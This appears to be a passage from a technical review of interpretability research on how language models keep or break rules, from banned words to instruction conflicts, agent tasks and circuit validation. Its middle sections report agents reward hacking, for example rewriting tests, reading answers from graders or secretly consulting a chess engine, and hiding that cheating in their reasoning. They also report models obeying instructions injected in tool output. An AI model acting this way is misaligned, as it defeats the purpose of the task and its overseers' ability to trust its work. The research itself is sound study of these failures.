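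The 91.2% isn't directly comparable with Qwen's results, because a Taboo player has up to 30 words and many ways to describe something, while a one-word question often has no good answer besides the target. GPT-OSS-20B, the other model, gave valid descriptions 97.4% of the time when it reasoned first and 72.2% when it didn't.

The last row of the table is for a steered model that never saw the forbidden words. Candussio and colleagues picked the sparse-autoencoder feature that responded most to each word and pushed the model's activations away from those features. This helped, but much less than listing the words in the prompt. The right word was also easier to guess from the steered descriptions than from those written with the list. When Gemma was the guesser, the right word was among its ten most likely answers for 21.1% of the steered descriptions and 11.3% of those written with the list.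 The steering evidently left many of the associations in place. That fits the probe results, in which a model can follow a ban while still representing what the ban is about.

### Components that work against each other

Wang and colleagues studied nearly the same task about two years before Rana, but with a different pair of prompts. Llama-2-7B-chat had to complete sentences such as "The Golden Gate Bridge is in the state of". One prompt forbade the right answer, "California", and the other forbade a wrong one, such as "Florida". Both prompts contain a ban, so the comparison isolates the effect of forbidding the right answer, which lowered that answer's odds more than a thousandfold on average.

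The researchers split the final state into 1,057 components and copied these from the first prompt's run into the second's, starting with the most important. Copying the first 35 (28 attention heads and 7 feed-forward blocks) reproduced the full suppression. These components worked in quite different ways, and the researchers tried but could not fully explain what determined where even one of the heads attended.

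Some of the heads also suppressed words that merely appeared in the prompt, even when those words weren't forbidden. With the irrelevant word "floor" forbidden, the model answered "California" 96.3% of the time. When the prompt described the model as an assistant "from California", this fell to 17.7%, and the most likely answer became "San Francisco". Copying in the top suppressing head's output from the original run raised "California" to 37.3%, which confirms that this head was partly responsible. Mentioning a word can therefore suppress it as well as prime it. However, the study kept only facts that the model knew, and the 35 components explain suppression that works, so they can't show by themselves why it sometimes fails.

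Research on the word "not" explains failure more directly. *How Language Models Process Negation* (Zhou, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) compares the logits of two candidate answers for each of 648 pairs of sentences that differ only in a negation, such as "An animal that can fly is a" and "An animal that cannot fly is a". On the negated sentences, Llama-3.1-8B gave the right answer the higher logit only 50.5% of the time, no better than guessing. But adding the negation shifted the logits toward the right answer in 97.4% of pairs, so the model was responding to "not", usually without changing its answer.

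They then stopped the last token from attending to anything except itself and the first token of the prompt, from a chosen layer onward. Accuracy on the negated sentences rose to 67.8%, and to between 64% and 69% in the other five models. They chose the best starting layer for each model using the same sentences, so these figures are somewhat inflated. Still, the results indicate that attention in the later layers was promoting the obvious associate, such as "bird" after "fly", and competing with a weaker process that handled the negation correctly.

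This is nearly the reverse of what Rana found, where attention in the last layer opposes the forbidden word and the feed-forward block promotes it. The prompts may explain the difference. In "An animal that cannot fly is a", attention to "fly" promotes "bird", while in a prompt with an explicit ban, attention can also carry information about the ban. The role of feed-forward blocks also varies between studies. In Gemma-3-12B, Yoon and colleagues found feed-forward neurons that promote an alternative such as "Paris" when the model is asked what is not the capital of Spain, while the attention heads that retrieve "Madrid" become weaker. They attribute failures to suppression too weak to overcome the support for the original answer. All three studies describe some components promoting the unwanted word and others opposing it, but they disagree about which kind of component does which.

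In *Failure by Interference*, Rai, Moran and colleagues (2025) studied programming errors and tested such a contest by strengthening one side. They asked seven models of up to 7 billion parameters to close one to four parentheses in a line of code. Most did badly with three or four. Many components promoted the right number of parentheses in some cases and the wrong number in others, but a few were reliable. In CodeLlama-7B, one attention head was right almost 100% of the time, compared with 96% for the whole model.

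Rai and colleagues multiplied the outputs of the most reliable heads by a factor between 1.1 and 2. Strengthening ten heads raised GPT-2 XL's accuracy from 0% to about 100% on three and four parentheses. Raising the logit of a single answer could not have done this, because the same heads and factor had to work for different correct answers. The models therefore had the necessary information but gave it too little weight.

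More than one set of components can produce this result, though. In Pythia-6.9B, two non-overlapping sets of four heads each brought accuracy to about 100%. The examples were also synthetic and nearly identical in form. Gains on arithmetic were smaller, and the largest was from 14% to 35%, for multiplication in Pythia-6.9B.

The same experiment would be a good test of Rana's account. A researcher could strengthen the attention heads that oppose the forbidden word, or weaken the feed-forward block in layer 27, and count how many violations disappear. The researcher would have to choose the heads using one set of forbidden words and run the test on another. The model should also still say "Paris" when the prompt bans "London", since an intervention that suppresses every obvious answer would reduce violations without making the model better at following the rule.

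## Conflicting instructions, long reasoning and agent tasks

A model that answers "Paris" despite a ban gives the answer it would have given without the ban. But when a system prompt sets a rule and a later message contradicts it, a model that breaks the rule does so by following the later message instead of the system prompt. A general tendency to follow instructions therefore no longer favors keeping the rule.

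*IH-Benchmark* (2026) describes this as a matter of instruction hierarchy, meaning which instruction prevails when sources of different priority conflict. The system prompt normally outranks the user's messages. *Where Instruction Hierarchy Breaks* (2026) defines the instructions that a model should follow as

active instructions = all instructions − those that conflict with one of higher priority

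The model has to identify the instructions, work out which ones are active, and write an answer that follows them. The Paris ban doesn't require the second step, since nothing in the prompt contradicts it.

Minimal pairs can test how a model chooses between conflicting instructions. Suppose the system prompt says "Answer in English" and the user writes "Answer in French". Deleting the user's sentence removes the conflict, but also the mention of French. Swapping the two sentences keeps every word but reverses both their priority and their order, so a component that favors the latest instruction would also respond. Putting both sentences in the user's message, in each order, would measure the effect of order separately.

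Zeng (2025), in *Who is In Charge?*, used probes and steering to study conflicts between instructions. Signals of a conflict and its resolution appeared in early layers, with separate subspaces for system-user conflicts and for conflicts involving social cues, such as authority or consensus. The model detected system-user conflicts more strongly, but resolved only the social ones consistently. Steering made it follow instructions more, whatever their source. This does little to help with a hierarchy, which requires the model to follow one instruction over another.

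Another approach strengthens only the system prompt. *Instruction Following by Principled Attention Boosting of Large Language Models* treats the conflict as a competition mediated by attention, and adds a constant b to the attention scores of the instruction's tokens before the softmax. This multiplies their weight relative to the other tokens by exp(b). If the system prompt gets 10% of a head's attention, b = 2 raises its share to 45% and b = 5 raises it to 94%. The paper warns that too much boosting suppresses information the answer needs, and in this example b = 5 leaves only 6% of the head's attention for all other tokens.

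### Copying rule-keeping states into rule-breaking runs

Wen and colleagues looked for the layers that determine which of two conflicting instructions a model follows. They gave five models of 4 to 32 billion parameters a system prompt that assigned them the role of a company's customer service assistant and told them to decline unrelated requests. Some of the 300 test messages openly told the model to abandon this role, some did so in disguise, and the rest were ordinary questions. The researchers call a run "compliant" if the model obeys the contradicting message and so breaks the system prompt's rule.

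For each layer, they averaged the state of the last prompt token over runs that kept the rule, and copied this average into runs that broke it. They also replaced only the output of the layer's attention or feed-forward block. These are some of the flip rates for Qwen3-4B, which has 36 layers:

| Layer | Whole state | Attention only | Feed-forward only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.6% | 1.2% | 1.2% |
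| 16 | 15.5% | 6.0% | 9.5% |
| 24 | 90.5% | 21.4% | 21.4% |
| 36 | 88.1% | 7.1% | 17.9% |

The best layer reversed 77% to 92% of violations, depending on the model, and was always late in the network, 63% to 91% of the way through. By contrast, a probe could distinguish contradicting messages from ordinary ones with at least 80% accuracy at every layer.

Wen and colleagues summarize this as a model that knows early and acts late. "Knows early" is a generous reading of the probe, which only has to recognize differences in wording. The messages were just as easy to detect in the base version of Qwen3-4B, which had no instruction training, yet it broke the rule 65% of the time, compared with 28% after training. "Acts late" applies only to the last prompt token, where a late rise is partly inevitable. The patches did not cover the tokens of the contradicting message, so earlier layers may play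 an important role there.

The table also shows that layer 24 doesn't produce the effect by itself. Neither of its two blocks reverses more than about a fifth of the violations, so most of the relevant information must already be in the residual stream before layer 24. Wen and colleagues therefore call the layer a point of leverage, not the place where the model first computes the decision.

Replacing only the part of Qwen3-4B's state along eight directions reversed 81% of violations, so most of the effect lies in a small subspace. In a slightly different version of this test, eight learned directions reversed 85.7% of violations and eight random ones reversed 38.1%. The learned directions clearly matter, but random ones also reverse a fairly high share.

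As further support, Wen and colleagues trained a detector of contradicting messages at several layers. Its AUROC was 0.993 at layer 24, compared with 0.888 at the first layer and 0.892 at the last. However, the detector distinguishes contradicting messages from ordinary questions and doesn't identify whether the model follows the rule. When they optimized added text to evade the detector, its detection rate for contradicting messages fell from 100% to 48%, but the model still broke the rule. The internal state that the detector measures can therefore change without changing the model's behavior.

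### One prompt with two outcomes

Wen and colleagues controlled for differences in wording between kept and broken runs by choosing prompts on which Qwen3-4B kept the rule in some sampled answers and broke it in others. They inserted various states at layer 24 of the last prompt token and measured how often the model kept the rule. The odds in the last column are calculated from these rates.

| Inserted state | Chance of keeping the rule | Odds compared with no patch |
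|---|---|---|
| None | 0.57 | 1 |
| Average of rule-keeping runs | 0.93 | 10 times |
| Rule-keeping state with matched content | 0.87 | 5 times |
| Average of rule-breaking runs | 0.54 | 0.9 times |
| Random vector of matched size | 0.15 | 0.13 times |

The random vector made violations more common, so general disruption can't explain the rise to 0.93. The timing also agrees with the main experiment. Through layer 16, no inserted state changed the chance of keeping the rule by more than 0.09. At layers 28 to 32, even the rule-breaking average began to make the model keep the rule, so those results are harder to interpret.

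The 0.54 is the most puzzling number. The rule-breaking average changed almost nothing, though it should have made violations much more common if layer 24 worked like a switch between the two instructions. Perhaps the rule-keeping average carries a general tendency to refuse, like the directions that other researchers computed from matched refusal requests, and the rule-breaking average lacks it. Patching the rule-keeping average into runs with ordinary product questions would test this. If the model declined those too, the patch would be making it refuse more rather than follow its system prompt better.

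Wen and colleagues conclude that the test rules out differences in content, but it does so only for the prompts that receive the patch, not for the inserted states. Runs on the same prompt are identical until the model samples its first word, so any useful difference between the two averages must come from differences between prompts. The state with matched content controls for this better, and it still increased the odds fivefold.

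For the same reason, the test can't explain why one run on a prompt breaks the rule and another keeps it. *Hallucination as Trajectory Commitment* (2026), a study of factual errors, uses a design that also covers later words. It runs one prompt repeatedly, then copies states between correct and incorrect runs at the same step of the answer. By that step the runs have different states, but they also contain different words. A state that follows "Sorry" will differ from one that follows "Sure" even if the words differ only by chance.

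### Other kinds of messages

The large effects depend on fairly uniform messages. This table gives results from the same study for other kinds, with the share of violations that each patch reversed at the given layer:

| Contradicting messages | Layer | Rule-keeping average | Random vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two public datasets with varied wording | 24 | 12% | 1% |
| Public dataset, extracted from documents and emails | 24 | 70% | 13% |
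| Public dataset, written by volunteers | 24 | 66% | 32% |
| Instructions inside retrieved text | 36 | 43% | 43% |

Wen and colleagues emphasize that layer 24 is the best layer in all three tests on public datasets. But in the first row, the patch left 88% of the violations in place, so the same peak there is weak evidence about what causes most of them. A mismatch between the inserted states and the messages doesn't explain the patch's low success rate, since averages from the original customer service tests did slightly better (19%) than averages from the public datasets.

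For instructions inside retrieved text, the rule-keeping average did no better than a random vector. Wen and colleagues argue that averaging over the texts' 300 topics blurred the difference between keeping and breaking the rule. In a smaller set of such texts, an average from direct messages reversed 95.5% of 44 violations, while an average from the set itself reversed 15.9%. This supports their explanation, but a strong tendency to refuse might also reverse violations, whatever their cause.

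### When reasoning comes before the answer

Reasoning models write out intermediate steps before answering, so a violation may come thousands of tokens after the rule. When Wen and colleagues let Qwen3-4B reason, the same kind of patch reversed at most 21% of violations. A patch at one prompt token leaves the rest of the prompt unchanged, and the model can use that text again at every later step. In Qwen3-30B-A3B, which sends each token through only part of the network, the patch reversed 6% of violations, barely more than the 4% reversed by a random vector.

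Long answers also make runs difficult to compare. If two runs have a 0.1% chance of picking different tokens at each step, they have about a 5% chance of still being identical after 3,000 tokens. After the first difference, the same token position may hold part of a calculation in one run and part of a conclusion in the other.

Im, Oldfield and colleagues (2026) solve this in *Interpreting Model Reasoning Through Behavioral Counterfactuals* by holding the response fixed. They asked two reasoning models, Gemma-4-E4B-it and DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B, whether a story's author had acted wrongly. The prompts in each pair differed only in whether the user added that they thought the author was in the wrong. That addition is a suggestion, not a rule, but the method would work for rules too. They gave the model the same written response after each prompt, so each position in the response held the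 same token in both runs even though the prompts differed in length. They then compared the model's predictions for every next token.

They measured the difference between the two sets of predictions by the KL divergence, which is zero when they are identical. A patch's success is

recovery = 1 − (average divergence after the patch / average divergence before it)

A patch that reduces the divergence from 0.50 to 0.40 has therefore recovered 20% of the suggestion's effect.

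The suggestion reduced accuracy from 76.2% to 72.6% in Gemma and from 72.3% to 62.5% in DeepSeek. Im and colleagues found explicit mentions of the suggestion in only 4 of Gemma's 500 responses and 113 of DeepSeek's, though their keyword search may have missed some. To find influential positions, they trained a small network to edit the model's states so that its predictions matched those under the other prompt. The most important edits were often at the question, which follows the suggestion, and at line breaks, indents and punctuation.

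They then tested these positions by patching the model's own states. Patching the question and the filler tokens together recovered 16.2% of the suggestion's influence in Gemma and 19.3% in DeepSeek, while patching the same number of random tokens recovered much less. These positions evidently carry part of that influence, but more than 80% of it remains unexplained.

Fixing the response also hides some of a prompt's effect. If the suggestion leads a model to call the author "dismissive", both runs will contain that word, and it will influence later sentences equally in both. But fixing the response lets researchers see where a prompt still matters. With a response that breaks a rule, they could find the sentence where the rule stops making the next step toward the violation less likely.

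### From answers to actions

An agent is a model that carries out a task by taking actions, such as running a program or searching the web, and reading the results. Its first action can be as easy to influence as a one-word answer. *How Do Agentic LLMs Decide to Call Tools?* (2026) uses pairs of requests with different verbs, one calling for execution and the other for analysis. In early layers, the model's internal state at the verb controls whether it calls a tool. In later layers, this influence moves to the last prompt token. A patch there at layer 24 produced a tool call for every held-out analysis request.

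Many agents also reason before they act. Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, trained probes on GPT-OSS-20B as it navigated a grid. The model's activations held more information about the grid's layout and moves further ahead before it reasoned than after. After reasoning, they mainly reflected the next move, whose probability was by then close to 1. Patching the activations just before the action may come too late, because the written reasoning has largely settled the choice.

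Wen and colleagues tested Mistral-7B on agent tasks in which a tool's output contained a contradicting instruction. The model took the unwanted action in 36 of 62 cases on one benchmark and 10 of 24 on another. A probe detected the instruction perfectly from the first layer, but a probe for whether the model would obey it had an AUROC of only 0.72 on the first benchmark and 0.54 on the second. Patching in the rule-keeping average worked no better than patching in a random vector at any layer, either at the last prompt token or at the token where the model committed to the action. They suggest that the decision is spread over many generated tokens, and leave testing this by patching several steps together to future work.

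### Do prohibitions reduce reward hacking?

Much of the recent work on rules for agents concerns reward hacking, which means gaming a task's scoring instead of doing the task as intended. An agent might rewrite the tests that are supposed to check its program, for example. Researchers have run the same tasks with and without a prohibition, or with weaker and stronger ones:

- *ImpossibleBench* (2025) uses programming tasks whose tests contradict the instructions, so an agent can pass only by cheating.
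- Kouremetis, Dawson and colleagues (2026), in *Every Model Cheats*, gave 22 models 23 security puzzles. Cheating meant searching for published solutions or reading the answer from the test system.
- Prasad, Anto and colleagues (2026), in *BAITBENCH*, planted shortcuts in data that raise an agent's public score but fail on hidden data.
- Meek, Cox and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Realistic Scenarios Through Representation Engineering*, ran Qwen3.5-27B on ImpossibleBench tasks with and without a list of principles against reward hacking.

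| Test | Models | No or weaker prohibition | Stronger prohibition |
|---|---|---|---|
| *ImpossibleBench* | GPT-5 | over 85% | 1% |
| *ImpossibleBench* | o3 | over 85% | 33% |
| Kouremetis and colleagues | 22 models | 33.0% | 18.6%, or 8.5% with a severe warning |
| Prasad and colleagues | seven agents | 60.2% | 54.0% |
| Meek and colleagues | Qwen3.5-27B | 27% | 2% |

Prohibitions usually help, but the size of the effect varies widely. GPT-5's 1% cheating rate doesn't hold on ImpossibleBench's larger software tasks, where it cheated 54% of the time with strict guidance and 66% with looser guidance.

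Some models also got worse, which the averages don't show. In the security puzzles, Gemini 3 Flash tried to cheat on 7 of 23 tasks with no prohibition, 16 with the standard one and none with the severe one. The severe version named even more forbidden actions than the standard one, which is evidence against the explanation that naming them gave the model ideas. Each task was run only once, so some of the increase may be chance. The severe version also included a warning that the run was monitored and that cheating meant automatic failure, so the threat may explain its success as much as the ban does.

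*CheatBench* (2026) comes closer to a minimal pair. In a chess task where agents could secretly consult a chess engine, the original prompt said the aim was to measure their ability to beat the best chess algorithms. Changing this one sentence to say the aim was to measure their chess ability with other players sharply reduced cheating in both models and eliminated it in one. Cheating fell even though neither sentence forbids anything, so a study of prohibitions needs a control that changes how the prompt describes the task without adding a ban.

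In the runs where both of Prasad and colleagues' automated judges found cheating, six of the seven agents showed signs of awareness at least 88% of the time. Failure to notice the shortcut is therefore probably not the main reason for violations. The behavior resembles that of a model that reads a rule but doesn't apply it, although what an agent writes is only indirect evidence of its internal state.

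Repeated violations within a run aren't independent, either. In *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (Roth, Samanta and colleagues, 2026), agents played several games in a row with access to files that contained the solutions. Once an agent had cheated, it almost always cheated again. In separate single-game tests, agents cheated less when the prompt told them to follow the rules, and less still when it explicitly forbade hacking, but some cheating remained.

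Prohibitions can also have drawbacks when they are in the prompt during training. In *Countdown-Code*, Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026) trained a model with a scoring system that it could game. Two versions of a prohibition kept cheating below 20%, but the stricter one reduced honest solutions to zero and the milder one left them at about 40%. *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* (2026) reports that prohibitions delayed and reduced cheating in four models during training but did not prevent it. In their written reasoning, the models often hid or disguised what they were doing.

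### Looking inside an agent that cheats

Of these reward hacking studies, only the one by Meek and colleagues examined and altered the model's internal states. The others measured behavior, so they can show that a prohibition works but not how.

The runs that Meek and colleagues studied averaged about 80,000 tokens, which makes it impractical to match them position by position. Instead, they compared passages within each run. They averaged the activations in sentences where the model was planning to cheat and subtracted the average over the rest of its reasoning in that run. They did the same for sentences where it declined to cheat, then took the difference between the two results:

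v_cheat = average over runs of (cheating sentences − other reasoning in the same run)

v_decline = average over runs of (declining sentences − other reasoning in the same run)

u ∝ v_cheat / |v_cheat| − v_decline / |v_decline|

Comparing passages from the same run keeps much of the difference between tasks out of the direction. Both kinds of sentence tend to come just before an action, and the two vectors had a cosine similarity of 0.35. The second subtraction, of one vector from the other, removes what they share.

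To steer the model, they limited how far its state could move along u:

new state = h − max(0, u · h − τ) · u

If the limit τ is 3, a state 5 units along u moves back to 3, while a state at 2 stays where it is. Capping activations this way reduced cheating from 27% to 3% or less without a significant loss of ability on the ordinary versions of the tasks. A vector trained directly to discourage cheating reduced it to zero.

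This is good evidence that a change in internal states can prevent violations even in long agent runs, but it doesn't show that the written principles work in the same way. The tokens most closely associated with u include "trick" and "disguise", so u may represent thoughts about trickery in general. Meek and colleagues also computed a direction from passages in which the model cited the principles. Sentences in which the model declined to cheat lay further along this second direction than sentences in which it planned to cheat, but that may be because citing a principle and declining to cheat both involve talking about honesty.

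A more direct test would hold their transcripts fixed, as Im and colleagues do with responses. The model would read the same transcript, up to the sentence before it cheats, once with the principles in the prompt and once without. Every token after the prompt would then match, so patching could show which states make the model less likely to cheat next.

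## Whether the components found are the mechanism

Meek and colleagues nearly stopped an agent from cheating by limiting one direction in its activations, but that direction may represent trickery in general. Many of the other results leave a similar question open. Saying that some heads or directions are how a model keeps a rule involves several claims, and each needs its own evidence.

### Five claims about a component

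Suppose a researcher has found ten attention heads that seem to make a model obey "Do not use the word Paris". The table lists claims the researcher might make about them, roughly from weakest to strongest.

| Claim | Evidence needed | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Information: the heads' output depends on the ban | A probe that separates a ban from a mere mention, tested on new forbidden words | The probe only detects the word "Paris" |
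| Effect: changing the output changes how often the model says "Paris" | Patches in both directions, with control patches for comparison | Control patches have the same effect |
| Specificity: the change affects this rule and not others | The same patch on prompts with other rules | The model breaks those rules too |
| Generality: the heads matter for every wording of the ban | Patches on wordings that played no part in finding the heads | No effect with "Avoid saying Paris" |
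| Uniqueness: no other set of components explains the behavior as well | A search for rival sets, and tests on which they disagree | A different set passes every test |

A component can be specific without being general, or the reverse. Heads that pass any instruction along to the answer would be general, because they would work for every wording of the ban, but not specific, because they would also work for every other rule. Heads that respond to "not" might be specific, with no effect on a request for lower case, but they would miss "Avoid saying Paris". Most of the experiments described so far concern information and effect.

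### Heads that were less specific than they looked

A study of grammar shows why testing other cases matters. "The man knows who the teacher liked" is a complete sentence because "who" stands for the person the teacher liked. If "that" replaces "who", the sentence needs an object after "liked", such as "her". Linguists call the link between "who" and the missing object a filler-gap dependency. Many English constructions contain one, including "It was the man that the boss scared".

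In *Fine-Grained Analysis of Shared Syntactic Mechanisms in Language Models*, Kumon and Yanaka (2026) patched activations between such pairs for seven constructions. In Pythia 1B, a small open model, the same few attention heads in the middle layers carried the information to the last token in all seven. Control sentences about capital cities gave a different pattern.

They also studied words such as "any" and "ever", which usually need an earlier word like "no", "only" or "if". The most important attention heads and feed-forward blocks differed across the eight constructions, and the researchers found no shared mechanism. A phenomenon that linguists treat as one may or may not have a single mechanism in a model, and the same could be true of a rule that people can phrase in many ways.

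Kumon and Yanaka then multiplied the output of three of the filler-gap heads by up to 2 and tested the model on BLiMP. Accuracy on filler-gap sentences generally rose, or stayed the same where it was already high. It also rose for several other kinds of grammar, including which noun a pronoun can refer to and agreement between a verb and a distant subject. They suggest that the heads may track sentence structure in general. If they had tested only filler-gap sentences, the heads would have looked specific to those sentences.

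Accuracy also rose on sentences with words like "any", which complicates the conclusion that these constructions share no mechanism. That conclusion comes from comparing patterns of patching effects, and those patterns can differ even if some heads help with all of the constructions.

The study also tried distributed alignment search, which trains a direction by patching. The method's results changed considerably on sentences with new vocabulary, while ordinary patching, which involves no training, gave a consistent pattern. The learned directions had probably picked up features of the training sentences. Directions learned for bans therefore need to be tested on new forbidden words, as probes do.

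### One task, many circuits

Generality is harder to establish for a whole circuit, because the method for finding circuits often gives a different one each time. Researchers usually compare two circuits by their Jaccard index:

Jaccard index = connections in both circuits / connections in at least one

Two circuits of 100 connections that share 60 have an index of 60 / 140, or 0.43.

Wu and colleagues made gradient-based circuit discovery more stable and found a separate circuit for each of 1,000 prompts. The prompts followed several templates, and in each the model had to choose a singular or plural verb after a phrase such as "The book on the table". In GPT-2 small, the templates fell into two groups. Circuits overlapped substantially within each group, but circuits from different groups shared almost no connections. Random variation in the search can't explain the low overlap between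 groups, since it would also reduce the overlap within them.

Wu and colleagues conclude that it may be impossible to find a complete circuit for a task, because people can phrase the task in endless ways. If so, a circuit that explains how a model follows one wording of a rule might not help explain how it follows another.

Overlap is an unreliable way to count mechanisms because the count depends on the similarity threshold chosen. Sun divided addition problems into 64 kinds by the number of digits in each number and compared how Gemma-2-2B's connections ranked in importance for each kind. With a threshold of 0.4, all 64 kinds belonged to one family, but with a threshold of 0.6 there were about five families. The model's accuracy is better evidence of a real difference between kinds, since it sometimes changed by more than 20 percentage points when the longer number came second instead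 of first.

### Testing whether circuits are interchangeable

Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, tested directly whether different circuits do different things. Their prompts contain five words, a target word, ten unrelated words, and then the first five again. The model has to continue with the target. They made four sets of prompts, ranging from rare words to common ones, and a fifth set that mixed them. They searched for circuits by removing connections one at a time and keeping those whose removal noticeably changed the output. They ran three searches for each set in each of five Pythia models, with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters, and found 75 circuits.

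In the largest model, circuits from different sets had an average Jaccard index of 0.37, but even two searches with the same kind of words reached only 0.39. Most of the difference between circuits therefore did not come from how common the words were.

The researchers next took the connections found for all five sets and added those found for only one, such as the rarest words. They measured how much this improved accuracy on that set and on the others:

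transfer efficiency = average gain on the other sets / gain on its own set

In the largest model, accuracy rose by 0.756 on a circuit's own set and by 0.733 on the other sets, which is a transfer efficiency of 97%. The lowest transfer efficiency for any model was 81%. So connections that seem specific to rare words help almost as much with common ones.

A likely reason is that the model has several routes for the same information, and each search keeps a different selection of them. Keeping only the connections that every search finds can therefore discard most of a mechanism. In the largest model, connections common to all five sets retained only 14% of the full circuit's accuracy. Connections found for at least three sets closed at least 99% of the remaining gap in every model except the smallest.

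The circuits aren't perfectly interchangeable. In the largest model, circuits found with rarer words were 92.1% accurate on common words, but circuits found with common words were only 71.7% accurate on rarer ones. Bayat Makou and colleagues attribute this difference to size, because the circuits from rarer words keep more connections. That explanation is plausible, but it means the smaller circuits leave out something the model needs for rarer words.

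A test that finds no difference is informative only if it would have detected one. To check this, the researchers trained small models on prompts that begin with a cue either to copy a word from the prompt or to ignore the prompt and give a memorized answer. In six of these models, disabling attention heads impaired copying but not memory, and disabling feed-forward blocks did the reverse, so the two instructions clearly used different parts. Transfer efficiency in these six models was about −6%. Because prompts with different cues differ in only one instruction, this is good evidence that transfer tests can separate the mechanisms of two instructions, at least in small models built for the purpose.

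Both circuit studies used verb agreement, but Wu and colleagues varied the template, while Bayat Makou and colleagues kept it fixed and varied the words. Within one template, the transfer efficiency was 94% to 99%. The two studies' results are compatible, because a model could use one mechanism for all the words in a template and a different one for another template. The nearly separate circuits might also be different selections from the same redundant routes, and overlap alone can't rule this out.

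To test whether the components found are the mechanism, researchers can run the circuit from one template on prompts from another. Wu and colleagues report one case where this failed. They patched a circuit from another prompt to encourage plural verbs, and the model favored singular ones. This is evidence that the model uses different mechanisms for the two prompts, but it is a single case.

The same test works for two wordings of a ban. If the circuit for "Do not use the word Paris" also reproduces the model's behavior for "Avoid saying Paris", the circuits found for the two wordings are probably samples of one mechanism, even if they share few connections. If it does no better than a random set of connections, the mechanisms probably differ. An intermediate result may only mean that the circuit is too small, so the researcher should repeat the test with more connections.

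The test must keep only the connections in the circuit. Many studies keep every connection that leaves a selected component. Doing so raised the accuracy of Bayat Makou and colleagues' shared connections by 0.22 to 0.85, and an increase that large may make even an incomplete circuit seem to transfer.

### Backup components

Backup components can hide how much a head matters. In the earlier example, a head lowered the logit of "Paris" by 3, but disabling it raised the logit by only 0.9. If a single backup head compensates for the rest, the researcher can hold that backup head at its usual output while disabling the first head, and the logit then rises by the full 3.

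If researchers don't know which head acts as the backup, they can disable components in groups. This also helps when layers have a larger joint effect than the sum of their separate effects. When Bayat Makou and colleagues removed each of 75 circuits in turn and kept the rest of the model, accuracy fell to zero for 69 circuits and to at most 0.44% for the others. Single connections were often replaceable, but the components outside a circuit could not do the task alone. As with patches, the control is to disable a random group of the same size.

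### Patches that open unused routes

The opposite error is also possible, in which a patch succeeds through a part of the model that normally does nothing. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, illustrate this with a network that turns an input x into the hidden state (x, 0, x) and then computes

output = 0 · h₁ + 2 · h₂ + 1 · h₃ = x

Only h₃ carries the input to the output. The first number varies but doesn't affect the output. The second is always 0, though changing it would affect the output.

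An input of 1 gives the state (1, 0, 1), and an input of 5 gives (5, 0, 5). Patching from the second run into the first along the direction (1, 1, 0) produces the state (3, 2, 1), and the output becomes 2 · 2 + 1 = 5. A successful patch should produce this output, but this one does so by giving h₂ a value it never has in a normal run.

Makelov and colleagues test for this in a real model by removing the part of a direction that has no effect on later computation and patching along what remains. They trained directions in GPT-2 small to switch its answer on sentences like the one about John, Mary and the bottle of milk. The table shows how much each patch reduced the right name's lead in logits over the wrong one. A reduction of more than 100% means the wrong name moves ahead on average.

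| What they patched | Reduction in lead | Answers flipped |
|---|---|---|
| Whole activation inside a feed-forward block | −8% | 0% |
| Learned direction in that activation | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| Only the part that affects the block's output | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Whole residual stream | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| Learned direction in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| Only the part that later computation uses | 127.5% | 63.1% |

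The direction in the feed-forward block loses most of its effect in this test, so it probably works like the patch in the small network. The direction in the residual stream keeps most of its effect.

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, reject the word "illusion". They argue that if a patch flips only 4.2% of answers on a task GPT-2 gets right 91.6% of the time, the search has failed to find anything. But the flip rate can miss components that each contribute only part of an effect. The correct name's logit is about 3.5 higher than the other name's on average, so a patch that reduces this lead by 46.7% still leaves the correct name 1.9 ahead and the answer unchanged.

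Their other objection is that the test also rejects the genuine direction in the small network, (0, 0, 1). Patching with the part of it that affects the output, (0, 0.4, 0.2), gives 1.8 instead of 5, but this is because that vector is shorter than 1. Scaling it to length 1 replaces everything along the same line and gives the full 5, so the genuine direction passes. The misleading direction passes too, because the network has only one output and the parts of both directions that affect it lie along the same line. This network is therefore too simple to show whether the test works.

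A simpler check is to compare the effect of patching a learned direction with the effect of patching the whole state at the same place. Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, prove that the effects of perpendicular parts of a state approximately add up to the effect of the whole. If patching the whole state raises a logit difference by 1 and patching one direction raises it by 3, patching the rest of the state must lower it by about 2. In a normal run, the rest of the state changes too.

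Training tends to produce this situation because the usual objective rewards a larger effect without limit. In Qwen2.5-0.5B, a trained direction just before the output changed the log-odds three times as much as replacing the entire input did. Training directions to match the input's actual effect instead removed most of the excess across fourteen models. Even the residual-stream direction in the table looks somewhat inflated, since its effect is larger than that of the whole stream.

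Changing the eight directions that Wen and colleagues learned for conflicting instructions reversed fewer violations than changing the whole state did. This is reassuring, though the directions could still have a larger effect than the whole state without it showing in the flip rate. Even a direction whose effect is no larger than the whole state's may not be the only one that works, since Venkatesh and Kurapath found steering directions that were interchangeable.

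### Several explanations for one network

Even a perfect test result may not single out one explanation. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, trained a network to compute XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. The network had only two hidden layers of three neurons, so they could check every possible circuit. They found 85 that computed XOR perfectly, and each had an average of 536 consistent interpretations in terms of logical operations. They also searched the network for places that matched either of two candidate algorithms and found 159 perfect matches, including some for each.

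Larger networks usually had more explanations. The median number of interpreted circuits rose from 38 with two neurons per hidden layer to 910,000 with five.

A model told not to answer "Paris" might lower the logit of "Paris" by 4 or raise the logit of "Lyon" by 4. If these are the only possible answers, both changes give the same probabilities. Adding "Marseille" as a third possible answer distinguishes them, because only lowering the logit of "Paris" changes the odds of "Paris" against "Marseille". Researchers can therefore rule out explanations by testing cases where the explanations predict different results.

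Méloux and colleagues discuss several responses. One is to accept any explanation that predicts and controls the model's behavior, which may be enough for someone who only wants to prevent violations. Another is to require that an explanation also account for the components it leaves out. Training a network on several tasks at once reduced the number of explanations, so the problem could be less severe in language models, although their size tends to make it worse.

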